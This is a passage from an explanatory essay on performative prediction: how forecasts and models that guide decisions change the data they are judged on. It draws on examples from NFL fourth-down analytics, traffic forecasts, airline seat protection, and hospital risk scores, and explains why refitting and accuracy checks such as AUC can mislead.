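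Differences in team strength are harder to remove. Aggressive teams may be better or worse than cautious ones for other reasons, and the usual correction is to adjust for the bookmakers' odds. But bookmakers know which coaches go for it. If their odds already include the benefit of good fourth-down decisions, adjusting for the odds removes part of the effect being measured.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a fourth-down model. Yurko and colleagues ran a similar check, forecasting each season with a model that left it out of the fit, but they fitted the model to seasons both before and after it. Their data also ended in 2016, before most of the change in behaviour.

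One reason for the gap may be that game results are too noisy to show small effects. By Romer's figures, correcting the mistaken kicks would change the win probability of an average position by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Measuring a share of wins with a standard error of a tenth of a point takes about 250,000 games, or more than 900 NFL seasons of 272 games each. Expected points and the success rates of single plays would be much easier to test, because every season has thousands of scores and hundreds of fourth-down attempts.

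Model builders have mostly dealt with change by refitting their models. The expected-points model in nflfastR, the main nflverse software package, includes the period of each play as an input, divided into 2006 to 2013, 2014 to 2017, and 2018 onwards. The value of a field position can therefore differ between periods, but the model doesn't separate the effects of new kickoff rules, stronger kickers and bolder coaches. It also gives a cautious team in 2025 the same values as an aggressive one.

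Sports Info Solutions' *A New Expected Points Model* describes how the company checked its old model's calibration and then refitted it. The old model used down, distance, field position and whether the offence was at home. In the fourth quarter, it forecast too few points for teams that were behind, which tend to hurry, and too many for teams that were ahead, which tend to use up the clock. These errors partly cancel when averaged over all teams. The company added the time left and whether the offence was winning, losing or tied in the last ten minutes, and the forecasts for professional games then matched the results much better.

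This repair worked because the clock and the score affected teams' behavior in the same way in every season. More detail about the clock would not help a model account for a change in coaching policy, because a team in 2025 can act differently from a team that faced an identical game situation in 2014.

### What caution costs one team and a whole league

Yam and Lopez's matching study estimated that teams lost about 0.4 wins per year by being cautious on fourth down. Lopez later used exact distances and estimated 0.22, or about one win every four or five years. Dividing the wins lost by the average gain per decision implies about ten such decisions per team per season.

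These estimates assume that one team changes while its opponents carry on as before. They cannot hold for every team at once, because each game has only one winner. If all 32 teams gained 0.4 wins, the league would have about 13 more wins than games.

Let $g$ be the gain for a team that is the only one to adopt the advice, and let $s$ be the share of its opponents that have adopted it. If teams are otherwise equal and the gain against each cautious opponent stays the same, a team's wins compared with the league average are

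$$\text{adopter: }(1-s)\,g,\qquad \text{cautious team: }-s\,g$$

With $g=0.4$, the first team to go for it more often gains 0.4 wins. Once half its opponents do the same, it is only 0.2 wins above average, and a team that still kicks is 0.2 below. The advantage falls to zero when every team has switched.

The difference between adopting and not adopting is $g$ throughout. The same is true in the invented game from earlier. If each team starts with the ball half the time, a lone adopter leads by (1.74 − 0.96)/2, or 0.39 points on average, and two adopters are level. A team therefore gains 0.39 points by adopting, whether or not its opponent has. In the real league, $g$ may change as more teams adopt. Romer expected general adoption to strengthen the case for going for it, but opponents who prepare for more attempts would weaken it.

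So an owner who hired an aggressive coach in 2025 because of the matching study might see no rise in wins even if the study was right, because much of the benefit would be no longer falling behind teams that had already changed. A few seasons wouldn't settle the matter either, because luck alone moves an evenly matched team's total by about two wins a season in either direction, five times the largest of these estimates.

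## Retraining on data that the advice has produced

When behaviour changes, analysts usually refit their models on newer data, as the builders of football models have done. If an outside event such as a new kickoff rule changed the behaviour, the refitted model catches up. But if people were responding to the model itself, they will respond to the new version too, and the data behind it will go out of date as soon as they start using it. Repeated cycles of refitting and response may settle down, swing back and forth or drift steadily in a bad direction.

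Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the terms that most later work uses. Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define a model. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that appear once people use model $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits a data point $z$, for instance by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

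$$PR(\theta)=E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. It is hard to find because $\theta$ affects both the forecasts and the data, and analysts rarely know the distribution map. Refitting is simpler, since it takes the data from the current model $\theta_t$ as given and looks for the best fit to them:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

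A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data that its use produces.

### A traffic forecast that changes the traffic

Suppose a navigation service publishes the expected delay on a main road each week. If it forecast no delay, the delay would average 10 minutes. For each minute of delay forecast, enough drivers take another route that the average delay falls by half a minute, so a forecast of $\theta$ minutes leads to an average delay of $10-0.5\theta$ minutes. Under squared error loss, the forecast that best fits a week's data is that week's average delay.

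If the service starts with a forecast of 10 minutes, the delay averages 5. The next week it forecasts 5 and the delay averages 7.5. The week after, it forecasts 7.5 and the delay averages 6.25. The forecasts settle at 6.67 minutes, where the forecast equals the average delay it produces. Each new forecast is half as far from that value as the one before.

Now suppose drivers respond more strongly, so that the average delay is $10-1.2\theta$. A forecast of 4.55 minutes would come true, but refitting moves the forecast away from that value. If the service starts nearby, at 5 minutes, its next forecasts are 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and each swing is a fifth larger than the one before. The formula must eventually break down because a delay cannot be negative, but the forecasts are useless by then.

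These swings arise because the service refits on the latest week alone. If it averages all the weeks so far, the forecasts settle quickly even with the strong response:

| Week | Mild response, latest week only | Strong response, latest week only | Strong response, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.76 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 5.49 | 4.55 |
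| Stable point | 6.67 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses linear loops like this one and offers two other ways to control them. One is to penalise large forecasts when fitting the model. Refitting then settles when $|b|<1+\delta$, where $b$ is the response to the forecast (here −1.2) and $\delta$ is the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 is enough in this example, but the forecasts settle at 3.7 minutes while the delay averages 5.6, so the analyst has to correct for the penalty.

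The other way is to calculate the stable point from three successive forecasts. The forecasts 5, 4 and 5.2 changed by −1 and then by +1.2, so the response is 1.2/(−1), or −1.2. The delay without any forecast is therefore 4 + 1.2 × 5, or 10 minutes, and the stable point is 10/2.2, or 4.55. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same over the three rounds, and with real data the averages would contain noise.

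### When refitting settles

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

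The other two terms describe the loss. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best fit. When $\gamma$ is small, many models fit almost equally well, and a slight change in the data can move the best fit a long way. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much changing a data point can alter the slope of the loss, and therefore how strongly that change can affect the fit.

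Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and the condition requires this factor to be less than one. In the traffic example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The mild response ($\varepsilon=0.5$) satisfies it, but the strong response ($\varepsilon=1.2$) does not.

If the loss is not strongly convex, even a tiny response of the data to the model can keep retraining from converging. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, where $y$ is the outcome and $\theta$ is the model's parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1. The best fit is then the end of the range with the opposite sign to $y$. If $y$ takes the same sign as the current $\theta$, each refit moves $\theta$ to the other end, however small $y$ is.

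The condition guarantees convergence but is often stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter three facts, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Repeated refitting settled within a few rounds when these facts were hard to alter, but did not settle when they were easy to alter. A variant that moved the model only a small step each round also settled when applicants responded weakly, although none of the response strengths in the simulation met the condition that guarantees this.

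### Responses that jump

The condition also assumes that a small change in the model causes a small change in the data. This assumption often fails for advice because people act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff then graduate much more often than pupils just above it.

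If the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no stable point, where retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. For example, a road might jam whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or less and stay clear whenever it is higher. A forecast of 0% then produces a jam, which raises the refitted forecast to 100%, and that forecast produces a clear road. If the model is always refitted on only the latest day, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

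The run-pass game from earlier behaves the same way if defences adapt fully each season and offences occasionally depart from the advice. When offences are advised to pass every time, defences guard the pass, and the records show runs gaining 6 yards and passes 3. The refitted advice is therefore to run every time. Defences then guard the run, passes gain 9 yards and runs 2, and the advice switches back to passing. Offences average about 2.5 yards per play over the two seasons, compared with 4.8 in equilibrium.

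A jump does no harm if the advice stays the same after the refit. In the invented fourth-down game, refitting after both teams have taken the advice changes the values, but the advice is still to go for it, so further refits change nothing.

Farina and Perdomo prove a result that holds however people respond, even if their responses jump. It applies to any *no-regret* method, one whose average loss over many rounds comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If an analyst runs such a method and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, because no single model would have fitted the mixture's data noticeably better. Refitting on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. On the road that jams, refitting this way gives forecasts of 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%, which approach 50%.

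They also report a recent proof that finding one stable model, without mixing, can be as hard as the problems in a class called PPAD, which computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Mixing avoids that difficulty but guarantees only a good fit to the data the models produced.

### Why a stable model need not be the best one

Refitting compares all models on the same data, which the model now in use produced. To find the performative optimum, an analyst would have to evaluate each model on the data that model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

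To put numbers on their example, suppose a course has two groups of students. If everybody received a forecast of 50%, 60% of one group would pass and 40% of the other. Each point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the real chance of passing by 0.3 points in the same direction, perhaps because it encourages or discourages the student. The stable forecasts are 64.3% and 35.7%, which match the pass rates they produce. Forecasts of 75% and 25% produce pass rates of 67.5% and 32.5%, so they are wrong, but their average squared error is lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230. They push the pass rates further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Refitting would move these forecasts to 67.5% and 32.5%, and further refitting would gradually return them to the stable point.

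The stable point and the optimum are close together if the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they differ by at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves. Analysts can easily check whether a model is stable by refitting it on the data it has produced. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

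Both definitions are based on how well a model predicts. But a business that uses forecasts to make decisions cares about revenue, and a stable model can be disastrous for revenue.

### The airline spiral-down effect

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different fares. If an airline sells too many at a discount early on, it has none left for late customers who would pay more, so it holds some back. The number it holds back for the full fare is the *protection level*.

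The standard way to choose this number is Littlewood's rule. Let $f_1$ be the full fare, $f_2$ the discount fare and $D$ the number of customers who want a full-fare ticket. A discount sale brings in $f_2$ for certain. Holding the seat back brings in $f_1$ only if enough full-fare customers come, so the airline should protect seats up to the level $L$ where the two are equal:

$$f_1\,P(D>L)=f_2$$

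With fares of $300 and $210, for example, it should protect another seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is above 70%.

The airline estimates the distribution of $D$ from past full-fare sales. However, many customers buy a discount ticket if they can get one and pay the full fare if they cannot, so the number of full-fare sales depends on how many discount seats the airline offered.

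As a simplified example, suppose full-fare sales always equal 80% of the seats an airline protects for them, and the airline protects as many seats on each flight as it sold at full fare on the previous one. It starts by protecting 40 seats and sells 32 of them at full fare. It then protects 32 and sells 25.6, then protects 25.6 and sells 20.5. By the eleventh flight it protects about four.

The airline is losing money, even though each forecast seems to correct an overestimate. A protected seat earns an average of $240 (80% of $300), compared with $210 for a discount seat. If the plane has 100 seats and the discount seats always sell out, revenue per flight falls from $22,200 to $21,000 as the number of protected seats drops to zero.

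The response, as defined above, is 0.8, so the convergence condition holds and refitting leads to the stable point of zero protected seats. Using all past data instead of the latest worked for the traffic forecast, but using all past flights here only slows the decline. The airline would still protect about 14 seats after a hundred flights, but the number would keep falling.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which this effect occurs. The faulty assumption is that demand for full-fare tickets does not depend on how many discount tickets are available. If discount and full-fare buyers are separate groups and the discount buyers come first, a count of everyone who wants a full-fare ticket does not depend on the protection level, and Littlewood's rule works.

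A shorter version of their study, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), shows that better record-keeping is not enough. Even if the airline also counts customers who arrive after the plane is full, it misses the flexible customers who already bought discount tickets, so the count still depends on the protection level.

Kleywegt and colleagues also simulated a flight with 100 seats and a discount fare of 70% of the full fare. The airline's model expected 75 discount customers followed by 75 full-fare customers. The simulated customers were, on average, 50 discount customers, followed by 50 flexible ones and then 50 who would buy only full-fare tickets. The best protection level was 95, but the airline's model recommended 70. When the airline instead started at 100 and kept updating the level from its full-fare sales, protection fell to the worst possible level in all ten simulated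 runs.

A rough calculation from the same assumptions gives expected revenue equal to about 96 full fares at the best protection level, 91 at the level of 70, and 71 with no protection. The wrong model would therefore cost the airline about 5% of its revenue if it were never updated, and eventually about a quarter if the airline kept refitting it.

### Beliefs that the data never contradict

An airline that protects no seats sells almost no full-fare tickets, which is what its model forecasts. The model is still wrong about what would happen if the airline protected 50 seats, but no flight provides evidence of this. Economists call such a situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Decision-makers choose the best action according to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything they observe. With $\hat{Q}$ for the values they believe in and $Q^{\pi}$ for the true ones under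 their policy $\pi$, the requirement is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{whenever }\pi(a\mid s)>0$$

Beliefs about actions the policy never takes can be anything, as long as they make those actions look worse than the ones it does take. A side might therefore gain a lot by changing its policy but have no reason to think so, unlike in the equilibrium of the run-pass game, where neither side can gain by changing.

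In a 2023 survey of performative prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The data at a stable point give no reason to doubt the model, even if a better one exists.

In a single round of advice, the harm comes from overestimates, because of the winner's curse. Over many rounds, retraining tends to correct overestimates but leaves underestimates in place. Suppose going for it gives a 42% chance of winning and kicking gives 40%, but the estimate from the few records of going for it is equally likely to be 46% or 38%. If it is 46%, teams go for it, and the new results bring the estimate down to 42%. If it is 38%, teams kick, so the estimate stays at 38% however many times the analyst refits the model.

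Football is partly protected from this, since third downs keep providing evidence about short-yardage plays and some coaches ignore the advice. A bank has less protection, because it never sees whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on the outcomes observed in such cases can misdirect the process and remove the guarantee that it will converge. They propose instead planning for the worst case within a range of plausible outcomes, which data on previously accepted people can narrow over time.

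### Public forecasts that come true

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a public forecast could be accurate. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for this reaction.

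Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome that follows when the published forecast is $\hat{y}$. If $R$ is continuous, there is at least one forecast $y^*$ that comes true:

$$R(y^*)=y^*$$

The outcome $R(\hat{y})$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the difference $R(\hat{y})-\hat{y}$ is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Since the difference changes continuously with the forecast, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1.

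Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast lowers that share by 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 58.3% would then come true. If each extra point instead raises the share by 0.2 points by attracting new supporters, a forecast of 62.5% would come true.

The theorem shows that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. In the traffic example with the strong response, refitting moves the forecast away from the accurate one. There can also be several accurate forecasts. If customers withdraw their savings only when they expect others to, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of calm can each come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

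*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find accurate forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast makes the response jump. For each new case, the method chooses a forecast at which past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts cancel out. After $n$ rounds, the forecaster keeps the forecasting rule from every round and picks one at random for each new case. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, both overall and within the groups of cases the forecaster chose to check.

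Such forecasts can be right on average and still almost useless. In Perdomo's example, the real chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, but has a squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing. Always forecasting 0% would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would then have a 1% chance of happening.

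The result also assumes that a forecast can affect the outcome of its own case but not the mix of cases. Fourth-down advice breaks this assumption, because a team that goes for it more often also changes which positions come up later. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures allows for such changes.

### Lasting effects and outside changes

So far, the same model has always produced the same data, whatever came before it. In practice people may still be adjusting to an earlier version. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of their examples, the average outcome $d$ changes according to

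$$d_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon d_t+\varepsilon\theta_{t+1}$$

and each refit sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and the forecasts start at 1, they go on to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 without ever settling. Without the term for the previous outcome they would go to 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18 and settle at 2.5. Memory lowers the largest response at which refitting settles from 1 to 0.5.

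The immediate effect of a forecast is therefore smaller than its eventual effect. Raising the forecast by one unit raises the next outcome by 0.6, but if the forecast stayed at that level, the outcome would eventually rise by 1.5. An analyst who measured only the first round would wrongly expect the forecasts to settle with repeated refitting.

Brown and colleagues also study waiting for people to finish adjusting before each refit. When some groups react later than others, waiting takes about as many rounds to settle as refitting every round, but it needs far fewer refits. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of models.

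Outside events also keep changing the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change in one formula:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$ is its share in round $t$. If this share never falls below $\alpha_{\min}$, the condition on the response becomes

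$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta}$$

which is easier to meet. If 30% of the data in the traffic example came from days when drivers did not see the forecast and the delay averaged 10 minutes, the strong response of 1.2 would shrink to 0.84 overall. The forecasts would then settle at 5.4 minutes.

However, the stable point now moves whenever $P_t$ does. If roadworks raised the average delay on those other days to 20 minutes, the stable point would move to 7.1. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from refitting, compared with using each round's stable model, has an upper limit that grows with the total distance the stable point moves. In their simulation based on 30,000 credit-card customers, some customers altered their details to improve their scores. A larger unaffected group helped when that group stayed the same, but hurt when it changed at random every round.

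Keeping old data can therefore damp the swings that a model's own advice causes, but it slows the model's adjustment to outside changes. A football analyst who weights every season since 2006 equally gets steadier estimates, but most of the data come from games played under the old kickoff rule. An analyst who uses only the latest season has games played under the current rule, but far fewer of them, and all by teams responding to recent advice.

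## Why accuracy checks mislead once a forecast guides decisions

A medical risk score estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as dying within a month, from facts like age, blood pressure and test results. Doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, and hospitals later check it by comparing its forecasts with what happened. But the treatment may have changed what happened, so the comparison no longer measures only how good the forecasts were.

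Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe in *When Predictions Shape Reality* how acting on a forecast can make it look wrong or right. If a model forecasts a high risk that a patient will return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, which makes the forecast *self-defeating*. If it forecasts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies, which makes the forecast *self-fulfilling*.

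### Two invented hospitals

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, none of whom receives a certain drug. Its risk score correctly gives 100 of them a 40% risk of death and the other 900 a 5% risk. Doctors then start giving the drug to the 100 high-risk patients, which cuts their risk to 10%. Thirty people who would have died now survive, but nine in ten of the score's warnings look like false alarms.

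At a second hospital, all 1,000 patients receive a burdensome treatment. The score again correctly gives 100 of them a 70% risk of death despite the treatment and the other 900 a 5% risk. Doctors decide that the 100 benefit too little and stop treating them. But the treatment was helping, and without it 95 of them die instead of 70, so the score's warnings now come true 95% of the time.

The *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a score ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

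| | Drug hospital, before | Drug hospital, after | Withholding hospital, before | Withholding hospital, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 10 | 70 | 95 |
| Deaths among 900 others | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of deaths the score had flagged | 47% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth, as opposed to one that merely turns out true. The second hospital's score caused 25 of the 95 deaths, so those predictions were self-fulfilling. The other 70 patients would have died anyway. Reading the individual records would not separate the two groups, because all 95 show a warning, no treatment and a death.

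### When a higher AUC means harm

A forecast can do harm and still pass an accuracy check, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hypothetical cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre forecasts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, so they die sooner, and the model separates the two groups better than before.

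The proofs cover a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and with the model they treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, the AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens and falls when it narrows. What that means for patients depends on which group's treatment changed:

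| Doctors used to treat | With the model they treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital that stopped treating its high-risk patients belongs in the top row, and the one that gave them a drug belongs in the bottom row.

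Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Some models did harm while their AUC rose, in a few cases by more than 0.1, even though the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme.

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the proofs do not cover past policies that already varied between patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, if a hospital adopted the model without a proper evaluation. The problem also affects regulation. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both plan to focus on how well medical AI predicts when they monitor it.

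### Models that stay calibrated

Calibration is a different check, of whether outcomes are as common as forecast. Both invented scores fail it once doctors act on them, because the death rate is 10% instead of the forecast 40% at one hospital and 95% instead of the forecast 70% at the other.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any model that changes outcomes must fail this check either before or after deployment. Let $f(x)$ be the forecast for patients in group $x$, and let $p_0$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities of the outcome before and after doctors use the model. A model that is calibrated both times satisfies

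$$p_0(Y=1\mid x)=f(x)=p_f(Y=1\mid x)$$

for both groups. The outcome is then exactly as common as before, so either doctors did not change a group's treatment or the change had no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is of no use for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model forecasts. If the second hospital's treatment had not affected that outcome for the 100 patients, stopping it would have spared them the side effects, and the score would have stayed calibrated. A model with more than one feature can also stay calibrated when changes cancel out. If 100 patients share a 40% forecast, and a new policy saves ten of them but kills ten others, 40 still die.

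In football, too, if a model's win probability was accurate when coaches followed their old habits, it must be too low for a team that gains from its advice.

If the model was calibrated to begin with and nothing else has changed, fewer deaths than forecast suggest that the decisions helped, and more deaths suggest that they did harm. In practice, other changes, such as a mild flu season, could also lower the number of deaths.

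### Treatment already in the records

Accuracy checks can mislead even before doctors use a model. According to *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025), developers build most clinical prediction models from data that include patients who had already received the treatment in question.

The best-known example is a mid-1990s project to predict deaths from pneumonia, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. On one data set, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned from the project's data that asthma lowered the risk of dying.

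The pattern was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that relied on the pattern would also do well on held-out records, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same care. If doctors had used such a model to send asthma patients home, more of them would probably have died. Those extra deaths would have made the model less accurate, whereas the score at the drug hospital became less accurate because it was helping patients.

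The harm never happened, because the project team kept the neural network out of the clinical trial. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but worried about similar patterns they could not see inside the network. They chose logistic regression, where they could find the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later found the same pattern in records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

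A useful model can create the same kind of false pattern. If the hospital that gives the drug refits its score on the new records, the score will give the high-risk patients a 10% risk, which is correct only as long as they keep getting the drug.

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The researchers set the mortality model to catch 90% of deaths (HealthDay, 2023) and measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors it did not flag.

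Mount Sinai explains the scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once after doctors have used it | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Build a mortality model after doctors have used a kidney-injury model | It loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

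The models interfere with each other because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. A hospital can therefore spoil the data for a mortality model without ever using one. These results come from a simulation, so the size of the losses depends on how well the simulated treatments worked. Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals record which patients' care a forecast influenced.

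Retraining can also lock in a harmful forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts one group's chance at 9%, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model puts the group's chance at 0%, and the hospital has no records showing whether better machines could now save such patients.

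### Evidence from hospitals

Most of the recent evidence that useful models can look bad also relies on simulated treatment. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model and changed patients' records as if doctors had acted on its alerts. The unchanged model's AUC fell sharply. When they raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points in further simulations, the share of bad outcomes the model appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low.

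They also derived a way to correct these figures. Let $D$ be a death, $A$ an alert, and $D_0$ a death that would have occurred if the hospital had not used the model. If doctors respond only to alerts, then

$$P(D_0\mid A)=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

where $CE$ is the model's effect on the overall death rate. At the drug hospital, 10% of the flagged patients died, the score flagged 10% of all patients, and its use lowered the overall death rate by three percentage points. The correction gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40%, which was the original forecast. This can show whether a model has become worse at predicting, but it requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. An analyst who knows $CE$ also already knows whether using the model saves lives.

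A 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, describes two studies of real sepsis alerts, one that checked outcomes and one that checked accuracy. The outcome study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When doctors confirmed an alert from a system called TREWS within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower. The doctors who responded quickly may have differed in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the entire reduction. The accuracy study tested a different, widely used system on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, with only 12% of alerts correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a poor result like this could partly reflect successful treatment, but we can't tell from the AUC alone.

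Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to study, because nobody sees how a patient would have done if treatment had continued. The best evidence concerns doctors' own forecasts for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed the deaths of 1,431 patients at one US centre. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought that with continued treatment the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. In 227 cases (16%), every expert who reviewed the case thought so.

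Those chances were mostly small. All the reviewers put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. Nobody can check these estimates, and the reviewers made them knowing that the patients had died.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. In the first week, missing eye reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 5 of 29 patients who later did well. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, and none of them did well.

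Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a modest chance of recovery. If each had a 15% chance, all 16 would still do badly about 7% of the time. However, Goetze and colleagues cite larger Korean and Italian studies, in settings where withdrawal was rare or absent, that also found no false alarms when two recommended signs were bad. Several bad signs together therefore seem reliable even when doctors do not act on them early. Acting on a single early sign is riskier, and in the US study half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 76 hours of the arrest.

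### Making outcomes easier to predict

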